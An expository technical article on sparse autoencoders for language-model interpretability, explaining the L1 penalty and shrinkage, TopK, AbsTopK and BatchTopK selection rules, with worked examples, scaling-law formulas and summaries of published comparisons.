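# TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing sparse autoencoders: how sparsity is enforced and how training differs

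## How a sparse autoencoder works and why sparsity must be imposed

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A rule must determine which directions each sum can use. The first sparse autoencoders for language models used a penalty on the size of the activations. TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing are three alternatives from 2024 meant to address defects of that penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to sparse coding research in the 1990s, which decomposed natural images into a few basis signals each and found a surprising match with cells in the visual cortex.

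### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Interpreting these activations one coordinate (one neuron) at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

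A common explanation is superposition. On this account, the model represents each feature, such as "this text is in Korean", as a direction in activation space. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do represent more features than they have dimensions. These features interfere with each other. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a reading along one feature's direction also picks up every overlapping feature present on the same input. The interference stays low as long as few features are present at once.

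Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition. The case for sparse autoencoders does not depend on the hypothesis, though. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if it missed some of what the model computes.

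If there are more features than dimensions, methods such as principal component analysis, which return at most one component per dimension, cannot give each feature its own component. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more hidden units, or latents, than the layer has dimensions. The total number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. The researcher picks the width before training, so it is not an estimate of how many features the model has, and some latents may match no feature.

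### Encoder, decoder and biases

Write x for one activation vector with d entries, and M for the width. The standard autoencoder computes three things in turn:

z = E(x − b) + c

f = ReLU(z)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias b from x so that the latents only have to represent how x differs from a typical activation. Bricken and colleagues initialize b to a kind of average of the data. The matrix E has M rows, one per latent. The dot product of a row with x − b measures how well the input matches the pattern that row detects. Adding the latent's bias from c gives its pre-activation, the corresponding entry of z. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the match must exceed.

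ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. What comes out is f, the list of M latent activations. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that latent's direction, a column of D, and adds the results to b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction of x. A latent with activation zero contributes nothing to it.

Bricken and colleagues use separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back. They found that latents with similar decoder directions have encoder rows that point further apart, which helps to distinguish similar inputs. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights (1 would mean the same direction).

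The encoder is also deliberately simple. Classical dictionary learning runs a separate optimisation for every input to find the best activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder because it scales to billions of data points and because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use. The second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its later proponents did not test it empirically.

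### Measures of sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the number of latents with a nonzero activation on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200.

The simplest measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖². It depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the mean activation. A normalised error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean.

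A small error could still fall on just the part of x that the model relies on. Loss recovered addresses this by putting x̂ in place of x while the language model runs, and checking how well the model still predicts the next token. Let H be the model's ordinary prediction loss, H(x̂) its loss with reconstructions in place, and H(0) its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

loss recovered = 1 − (H(x̂) − H) / (H(0) − H)

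If these losses were 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the result would be 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%.

That number makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder scores 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Differences of a percentage point or less near the top of this scale can therefore matter a good deal.

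### Why reconstruction error alone does not give a sparse code

If training minimised only ‖x − x̂‖², the autoencoder could reach zero error by using two latents for each coordinate of x, one that detects positive values and one that detects negative values, with all biases set to zero. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so a decoder that adds the first latent and subtracts the second copies the coordinate exactly. With 512 dimensions this takes 1,024 latents, of which about 512 are active on every input. We would learn nothing from these latents, because they are just the original neurons, each split in two.

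The same trick works after any rotation of the coordinates, so there are infinitely many such solutions, all with the same reconstruction error. In general, x supplies d equations for M unknown activations, and M is much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues compare the task to inverting a very rectangular matrix, which is possible only because the answer they look for is sparse. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches d. Something other than reconstruction error must therefore push the model toward few active latents. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) identifies the added penalty as what drives sparsity in the classical sparse coding objective.

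Sparsity can also be pushed too far. Karvonen and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, consider an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything by storing a separate direction for every possible activation, but it would be a lookup table that offers no insight. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good balance of error against L0 necessary but not sufficient for a useful autoencoder.

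### From L0 to the L1 penalty

The direct remedy would be to add L0 itself to the training loss, but L0 has no useful gradient. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss must change when a weight changes slightly. A latent adds one to L0 whether its activation is 0.19, 0.20 or 5.0, and adds nothing only when its activation is exactly zero. The slope is therefore zero everywhere else, and the gradient doesn't indicate which latents to switch off. Searching through the possible sets of active latents is also impractical. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) notes that exact L0 minimisation is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids a search that grows unmanageably with the size of the problem. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) does train on an L0 penalty, using an activation function called JumpReLU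 and an artificial slope near the point where a latent switches on.

The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations instead of counting them:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

Here λ is a coefficient that the researcher chooses. The L1 penalty has slope λ for every active latent, however small its activation, so it reduces the activation to exactly zero unless the reconstruction error would rise faster than the penalty falls. A penalty on the squared activations would leave many latents weakly active, because its slope shrinks as the activation does.

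One drawback is that λ sets L0 only indirectly. Bal squeezed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the result. The average number of active latents was 14.7 with λ at 0.003, 10.7 at 0.01, 7.9 at 0.03 and 4.4 at 0.1. No formula gives these numbers in advance, so anyone who needs a particular L0 has to try several values of λ.

### Shrinkage

The more serious drawback shows up with a single latent. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and the latent's decoder direction is already correct, so that only its activation f remains to be chosen. Training then minimises

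(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ. It equals zero at

f = a − λ/2

and if a is smaller than λ/2 the best permitted value is f = 0. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, the autoencoder reports 1/2, although it could have reported 1 and reconstructed the input perfectly. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. It takes the same amount from every active latent, so weak features suffer most in proportion: at λ = 1 a strength of 5.0 becomes 4.5, a loss of a tenth, while 0.6 becomes 0.1.

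The penalty removes latents that contribute little, as intended, but it also lowers the activations of the latents that remain, which does not make the code any sparser.

Bal measured the effect by freezing the set of active latents in a trained autoencoder and refitting only their activations to minimise the error. For an L1 autoencoder with about four active latents per input, the refitted activations were 22.5% larger on average, and the error fell by 91.2%. For a TopK autoencoder of similar sparsity, which has no penalty, refitting reduced the error by 64.8%, but the average activation changed by only −0.05%. The TopK activations were therefore also suboptimal, but not biased in one direction. The setting is tiny and artificial, so the percentages should not carry over to language models, but the contrast between the two methods is what the formula predicts.

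Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that scaling the activations back up after training repairs only part of the damage, because the penalty also affects which encoder and decoder directions the autoencoder learns.

### Why the decoder needs a fixed length

The L1 penalty also has a loophole, because it can be lowered without turning off any latents. Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the products f₁d₁, f₂d₂ and so on unchanged, and therefore x̂ too, but halves the penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) described this ambiguity of scale and the standard fix, which is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Each activation then measures how far its latent moves the reconstruction.

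At first, Bricken and colleagues let each training step change the length of each direction and reset it afterwards, so the gradient the optimiser used didn't match the change that remained. They got a small but real reduction in loss by removing the part of the gradient along each direction before taking the step.

Training can also fail by leaving latents unused. A latent that never activates receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments, which is why most training recipes include some way to prevent or revive dead latents.

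### Three inputs and five latents

A small example makes it easier to compare sparsity rules. Take an autoencoder with five latents and three inputs, A, B and C, for which the encoder has produced these pre-activations:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Active after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 4 |
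| C | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 4 |

A plain ReLU zeroes only the two negative entries, leaving 13 of the 15 latent activations nonzero. The average L0 is about 4.3 out of 5 latents, which is hardly sparse.

Suppose for simplicity that the five decoder directions do not overlap and that the positive pre-activations are the true strengths. The formula for a single latent then applies to each entry separately, and an L1 penalty with λ = 1 subtracts 0.5 from each. Input A keeps four latents, B keeps two and C keeps three, so L0 falls to 3. But the strongest entry is now 4.5 instead of 5.0, and the third latent on input C is 0.1, a sixth of its true value.

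TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealing reduce the number of active latents in other ways. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted to language models, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest pre-activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. P-annealing, introduced in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), keeps a penalty but applies it to activations raised to a power p, which falls from 1 toward 0 during training. As p falls, the penalty changes from the sum of the activations toward a count of the active latents.

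## TopK: keeping the k largest latents for each input

TopK fixes the number of active latents instead of penalising their activations. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone. L0 equals k by construction, so there is no λ to search over. Removing the penalty on activation size also removes the cause of shrinkage.

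The rule was used on small images before it was used on language models, in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). They objected that the penalties of the time made each hidden unit active on few training examples but did not guarantee a sparse code for any single example. Their autoencoder used the same weights to encode and decode, and it had no ReLU, so selecting the k largest values was its only nonlinearity. They evaluated the learned units by training a simple classifier on them. On the handwritten digits in MNIST, 1,000 hidden units with k = 25 gave an error rate of 1.35%, against 1.95% for a denoising autoencoder, which learns by repairing corrupted inputs. The error was higher at k = 40 (1.54%) and at k = 10 (2.10%), where the units no longer split a digit into parts such as strokes.

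Gao and colleagues applied the TopK rule to language models in 2024, at the suggestion of their co-author Gabriel Goh. They gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and increased the size from a thousand hidden units to 16 million latents. They wanted latents that a person can interpret, whereas Makhzani and Frey had used the rule to produce good inputs for a classifier.

### The forward pass

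In the notation used so far, a TopK autoencoder computes

z = E(x − b)

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest entries of z, and 0 otherwise

x̂ = Df + b

and its main training loss is just

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The TopK encoder omits the bias c. Gao and colleagues found that removing it did not change the final error but slightly slowed convergence. Their code also applies a ReLU to prevent negative activations, but the training curves with and without it are indistinguishable. With tens of thousands of latents and a small k, the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive anyway.

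Fixing the length of the decoder directions also becomes optional, since there is no sparsity penalty to reduce by rescaling them. Gao and colleagues still fixed it because doing so slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

With k = 2, TopK gives the following results for the three example inputs. As before, we assume that the decoder directions do not overlap and that the positive pre-activations are the true strengths, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the positive values that TopK drops.

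| Input | Latents kept | Values kept | Positive values dropped | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 5.0, 3.0 | 2.5, 2.0, 0.2 | 10.29 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 1.2, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 4.0, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 |

TopK reduces the number of nonzero activations from 13 to 6 and leaves the remaining values unchanged. The strongest latent on input A stays at 5.0, whereas the L1 penalty reduced it to 4.5. But almost all of the error is now on input A, because it has four strong latents and TopK keeps only two of them.

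### A threshold chosen anew for each input

TopK can also be described as a threshold that changes with each input. To leave exactly two latents active, the threshold must lie between 2.5 and 3.0 on input A, between 0.3 and 0.9 on input B, and between 0.6 and 0.8 on input C. Gao and colleagues note that, without the encoder bias, their autoencoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold is set separately for each example so that exactly k latents pass. Makhzani and Frey had already suggested finding the k largest values by adjusting a threshold until k remain.

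So whether a latent is active depends on the other latents as well as on its own match with the input. Latent 3 has a pre-activation of 2.5 on input A and is zero after TopK, while latent 2 has a pre-activation of 0.8 on input C and stays active. A zero may therefore mean that the latent's pattern is absent, or that it is present but k other latents scored higher.

Gao and colleagues saw what looks like this effect in GPT-2 small. The two most frequently active latents tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the context, while the other was active on about 35% and was stronger earlier. Both looked as though they would have been active on more tokens, at lower values, if TopK had not cut them off.

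### The backward pass

Write r = x − x̂ for the part of the input that the reconstruction missed. For a latent i that TopK selected, the gradients of the loss are

with respect to its activation: −2 dᵢ·r

with respect to its decoder direction: −2 fᵢ r

with respect to its encoder row: −2 (dᵢ·r)(x − b)

If the latent's direction points toward the missing part, dᵢ·r is positive, and gradient descent raises the latent's activation on inputs like this one. It also turns the decoder direction toward r. For a latent that TopK did not select, all three gradients are zero, because its activation is zero and stays zero when its weights change slightly.

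The selection contributes no gradient either, because a tiny change in the weights leaves the same k latents on top unless two pre-activations are exactly tied. TopK therefore needs no artificial slope like the one *Jumping Ahead* uses to train JumpReLU thresholds. On each input, the autoencoder trains like an ordinary linear one with k hidden units, and the set of units changes from input to input.

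The drawback is that a latent gets no gradient when it should have been selected but was not. In the example, latents 3 and 4 could have removed 10.25 of the 10.29 units of error on input A. They get no gradient from A, B or C because TopK selects latents 1 and 2 every time. They can become active on such inputs only if other inputs change their weights or if the pre-activations of latents 1 and 2 fall. A latent that never ranks among the top k on any input does not change. Gao and colleagues therefore combine TopK with an auxiliary loss for dead latents (AuxK) and initialize the encoder rows parallel to the decoder directions.

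Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found the same asymmetry when they added a penalty on pre-activations to TopK autoencoders for image models. One of their autoencoders ended with 25 dead latents out of 8,192 when the penalty covered only latents that TopK had selected at least once in the current batch, and with 933 when it covered all latents. The broader penalty lowered the scores of unselected latents, and the reconstruction error supplied no gradient to raise them again.

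The zero gradients also reduce computation. Only k latents per input are used in the decoder and the weight updates, so Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the rest. In theory, this cuts computation by up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass still takes a lot of computation, because finding the k largest pre-activations requires computing all of them.

### Tests against ReLU, Gated and ProLU autoencoders

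In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three alternatives, mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The first was the standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. The second was the Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which selects the active latents separately from estimating their strength, so that the penalty does not shrink the estimates. The third, ProLU, sets everything below a learned positive threshold to zero and passes larger values unchanged.

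With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. The gap between TopK and ReLU grew with width. TopK did even better when judged by how much the language model's predictions worsened with the reconstructions put back into it. With 131,072 latents, it beat all three alternatives on this measure at a given L0. TopK reconstructions also worsened predictions less at equal reconstruction error, which suggests that their errors fell more on directions the model uses little.

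The baselines were reasonably strong. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty coefficients for each and re-initialised dead latents four times during training. The baselines ended up with no more dead latents than the TopK autoencoders, so dead latents do not explain the gap. They also ran the comparison on GPT-4 and got consistent results, though they had less confidence in those runs. Still, Gao and colleagues were testing their own method. The comparison also predates BatchTopK and the JumpReLU autoencoders of *Jumping Ahead*, so it shows only that TopK improved on what was available in mid-2024.

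Gao and colleagues then tested whether shrinkage caused the difference. They froze the set of active latents and refitted only the activations, as Bal later did in the experiment on artificial features. For ReLU autoencoders, the refitted values were larger on average, as expected if shrinkage had lowered them. For TopK autoencoders, the values changed less and rose about as often as they fell.

In the same test, correcting the activations for shrinkage lowered the error of both kinds of autoencoder but closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the gap must come from which latents are active or from the directions the decoder has learned. The rescaling result of Rajamanoharan and colleagues also supports this conclusion.

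Gao and colleagues also compared how well simple text patterns could explain the latents, because lower error does not make latents easier to interpret. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a program that explains a latent as a collection of short token sequences, some with wildcards. For each text that activates the latent, the program finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced by filler. They measured the patterns' recall, the share of the latent's activations that the patterns predict, and precision, the share of predicted activations that actually occur.

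At the same width and a similar L0, explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents and slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times as high). Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can be weakly active on many unrelated tokens that no simple pattern covers, and each of these lowers recall. TopK sets most of these weak activations to zero. This may also explain the slightly lower precision, because a token can match a latent's pattern without the latent ranking among the top k. But Neuron to Graph captures only simple token patterns, so the result is weak evidence about latents that respond to more abstract properties of a text.

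Gao and colleagues also tested how well latents matched known features. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in Spanish or whether a person is an athlete, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. The best latents from TopK autoencoders generally predicted the answers better than those from ReLU autoencoders.

### How error depends on width and k

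Because TopK sets L0 exactly, researchers can change the width while k stays the same, which is awkward with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted one formula to the results. With n for the width and natural logarithms throughout, the normalised error is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

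where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor that no increase in width can remove. For n = 131,072, ln n is about 11.78. At k = 32, ln k is about 3.47, and the exponent of the first term is

−0.50 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 1.72 ≈ −1.51

so the first term is about 0.220. The exponent of the second is −1.32 − 0.29 ≈ −1.61, which gives 0.199. The same steps for k = 128 complete the table:

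| k | Term that falls with width | Floor | Predicted normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |

An error of 0.42 means the autoencoder leaves 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, which is a lot. About half of that error is irreducible.

The constant γ, which sets the interaction between width and k, is negative, so extra width helps more when k is larger. Doubling the width reduces the first term by only about 11% at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. If the formula holds that far, an autoencoder with k = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents, nearly nineteen times as many, to reach the error that k = 128 reaches with 131,072.

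Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor, because a sufficiently wide autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggest that part of the activations has little structure to learn. In a test on 768-dimensional random noise, the error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with roughly −0.26 for real GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look almost flat over any practical range of widths.

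The formula only applies while k is small compared with the dimension of the activations. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the trends began to deviate from it at around k = 256 and clearly broke down at k = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. Comparisons across widths also need care. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider autoencoder has more directions to choose from, so it can reach a low error more easily even if its latents are no better.

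### Overfitting to the training value of k

TopK is only a rule for selecting latents, so it is easy to train with one k and use another. If the latents were ordered by importance, using more of them should always give a better reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested this by changing k in trained autoencoders. The reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above the training k, then rose substantially. The language model's predictions worsened less than the reconstruction did. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey had also found that their classifiers did slightly better with more units than in training, using three times as many on MNIST and twice as many on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

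Raising k after training can worsen the reconstruction, because the added latents have pre-activations that training didn't correct on that input. Suppose training uses k = 32. On a given input, the latent ranked 50th contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the backward pass doesn't correct its pre-activation, which only has to be low enough to stay out of the top 32. If k is later raised to 64, the decoder multiplies this uncorrected value by the latent's direction and adds the result to the reconstruction. One such addition may help or do little harm, but dozens of them move the reconstruction away from the input.

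Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, is to train for two values of k at once:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the reconstruction error with k latents. For k = 32, each training step reconstructs the input once with the top 32 latents and once with the top 128, and gives the second error one eighth of the weight. The latents ranked 33rd to 128th therefore also receive a gradient. With this change, the error kept falling at every k the researchers tried, but it was slightly higher at the original k. After Multi-TopK training, one fixed threshold can also replace the per-input selection without making reconstruction worse, whereas an ordinary TopK autoencoder gets worse under a fixed threshold if L0 rises above its training value.

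*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by averaging the reconstruction error over every number of latents from 1 to 128. Each reconstruction adds one term to the previous one, so a single running sum produces them all. In their tests, a training step took about as long as with ordinary TopK, and using only every eighth value of k worked equally well. On Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, their single autoencoder matched or beat separate TopK autoencoders trained for k = 32, 64 and 128. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they had no visible loss at the largest k, although this evidence comes from only one model and one layer. They also found that overfitting to the selection rule is mild at the training L0. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold that gave the same average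 L0 of 64 lowered the explained variance only from 0.8577 to 0.8511.

Jacquier and colleagues again found that the error of ordinary TopK autoencoders, here for three image models, rose when they used more latents than the training k. They addressed this by bringing back a penalty, and tested two versions. The first is an L1 penalty on only the latents that TopK did not select for an input. It moves these latents toward zero without shrinking the activations that the decoder uses, so adding the unselected latents later does little harm. The second penalises the ratio of the sum of the pre-activations (after a ReLU) to their Euclidean length. Shrinking them all by the same factor does not change this ratio, which falls only when the total is concentrated in fewer latents. With either penalty, the error stayed almost flat above the training k, and reconstruction at the training k was no worse.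 Only the ratio penalty also helped when they used fewer latents than in training. An L1 penalty on all the latents, including the selected ones, damaged reconstruction much more as they increased its strength.

### TopK as a projection

TopK can look like an engineering shortcut, but it also follows from the classical theory of sparse coding. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive it with the help of the proximal operator. For a cost function R, the proximal operator takes a vector u and returns the vector v that minimises

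½‖v − u‖² + R(v)

The result is a compromise between staying close to u and having a low cost. Different costs lead to the familiar activation functions, if negative entries are forbidden in each case:

- If R is λ times the sum of the entries, the operator subtracts λ from every entry and sets anything that would become negative to zero. This is a ReLU with a shift, and the subtraction is the shrinkage of the L1 penalty.
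- If R is λ times the number of nonzero entries, the operator keeps an entry unchanged if it is at least √(2λ) and otherwise sets it to zero. This is JumpReLU.
- If R is zero for vectors with at most k nonzero entries and infinite for all others, the operator is TopK.

In the last case, dropping a positive entry uᵢ adds ½uᵢ² to the objective, and keeping it unchanged adds nothing. With at most k entries allowed, keeping the k largest minimizes the objective. TopK therefore returns the permitted code closest to the pre-activations. This is a projection onto the set of permitted codes. TopK constrains L0 directly instead of using the L1 penalty as a proxy.

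The encoder resembles the first round of a standard method for finding a sparse code for x. The method starts from a code of all zeros, then repeatedly takes a gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error and applies the proximal operator. With a step size of 1, the first round gives TopK(Dᵀ(x − b)). A TopK autoencoder uses only this round and replaces Dᵀ with a learned matrix E to make up for the missing rounds.

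A single round is not always enough, because the code closest to the pre-activations may not be the one that best reconstructs x. Suppose x − b is 3 times direction d₁ plus 2 times direction d₃, which is perpendicular to d₁. Another direction, d₂, has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with d₁ and is perpendicular to d₃. If the encoder uses the decoder directions themselves, the pre-activations are 3 for latent 1, 2.7 for latent 2 and 2 for latent 3. TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 1 and 2 and leaves out d₃, although latents 1 and 3 would have reconstructed x perfectly. A trained encoder can learn to give latent 2 a lower score for this input, but it has only one row per latent and must use the same row for every input.

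Makhzani and Frey proved when one round does find the right latents. Suppose x is exactly a sum of k unit-length directions with positive strengths, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the decoder. The k largest dot products identify the correct directions if

kμ ≤ (weakest strength) / (2 × strongest strength)

For k = 32 and equal strengths, μ must be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Autoencoders like those Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small can't meet this condition, because among 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least about 0.036. We therefore can't rely on the theorem's guarantee for language models. But the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up in the most harmful way, so TopK may still choose well on most inputs.

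### The case for keeping negative values

Zhu and colleagues use the projection view mainly to question its requirement that activations be nonnegative. Many concepts have two ends, such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment. If the language model represents the two ends as opposite directions, a single latent could represent both, with positive activations for one end and negative activations for the other. A TopK autoencoder needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to represent both ends.

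Their alternative, AbsTopK, allows negative values and keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. On input B in the example, with k = 3, TopK keeps latents 1, 2 and 3. AbsTopK keeps latent 5 (−0.4) instead of latent 3 (0.3) because latent 5 has the larger absolute value.

Zhu and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK on four language models of up to 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error in most settings. On six benchmark tasks at two layers of each model, it scored higher than TopK in 41 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, but on two tasks AbsTopK scored higher in every model and layer. One of these tasks measures whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession, and a latent that covers both ends of gender should help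 with that. The autoencoders used for these tasks had a k of about a tenth of the model's dimension, up to 256, which is more than most researchers use, so the benefit for very sparse codes is less certain.

Gao and colleagues provide some independent evidence that TopK autoencoders learn opposed pairs. Among the ten most frequently active latents in their GPT-2 small autoencoders, they often found two with a cosine similarity close to −1. But the less active latent always seemed uninterpretable. They suspect that it exists to cancel out stray activations of the other, which would make the pair a failure of training rather than a concept split in two. AbsTopK might remove such pairs too, but these pairs do not show that concepts with two ends are common. Signed latents are also harder to interpret, because each one's positive and negative activations both need explaining, and the training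 loss does not require them to have opposite meanings.

### Exactly k latents for every token

The first limitation Gao and colleagues list is that TopK makes every token use exactly k latents, which they consider probably suboptimal. They write that the constraint would ideally apply to the average L0, so that individual tokens could use more or fewer latents.

Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, and that the first token was by far the easiest. They suspect that later activations contain more features, since the model has more context to keep track of. This suggests that tokens differ in how many latents they need. A fixed k keeps the same number for every token, so it may keep latents that the first token doesn't need, and it drops latents that matter for later ones.

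The three example inputs show how much error this can cause. With k = 3, TopK has the same average L0 as the L1 penalty with λ = 1 and shrinks nothing, but its total squared error is 4.09, compared with 2.43 for L1. Nearly all of TopK's error comes from input A, where it drops a latent with a strength of 2.0, while on input B it keeps one with a strength of 0.3. Real activations are evidently less lopsided than this, since TopK beat L1 at equal L0 on GPT-2 small. In the example, though, keeping one fewer latent for input B and one more for input A would reduce the error.

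## BatchTopK: sharing one budget across a batch, then fixing a threshold

BatchTopK keeps the average number of active latents at k but lets individual inputs use more or fewer. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* as a modification of TopK that changes only the selection step. The encoder, decoder, reconstruction loss and auxiliary loss for dead latents stay the same.

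### Selection across a batch

Training processes inputs in batches, typically of 4,096 tokens. For a batch of n inputs and an autoencoder with M latents, BatchTopK works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all n × M pre-activations.
2. The rule pools them into one list, regardless of which input they come from, and finds the n × k largest.
3. It leaves those values unchanged and sets all the others to zero.
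4. The decoder reconstructs each input from whatever latents it has left.

With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and k = 32, the list has about 50 million entries. The rule keeps 131,072 of them, or 0.26%.

In the example with three inputs and k = 2, the batch has a budget of six. The six largest pre-activations are 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.2, and four of them belong to input A. As before, the squared errors assume that the decoder directions do not overlap.

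| Input | Values kept | Positive values dropped | Squared error | Squared error with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 10.29 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.40 |

BatchTopK leaves 4, 1 and 1 latents active, where TopK leaves 2, 2 and 2. Both keep six latents across the batch, but the total error is 10.79 with TopK and 1.99 with BatchTopK. Each dropped value adds its square to the error here, so no other choice of six would do better. TopK projects each input's pre-activations onto the codes with at most k active latents, and BatchTopK applies the same projection to the whole batch at once.

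With k = 3, BatchTopK selects the same nine latents that the L1 penalty with λ = 1 left active. Its total error is 0.18, compared with 4.09 for TopK and 2.43 for L1. The L1 error is higher than BatchTopK's only because the penalty shrinks the nine activations.

As in TopK, only selected latents get a gradient. Latents 3 and 4, which TopK did not select on input A, are now active on that input and so get a gradient from it.

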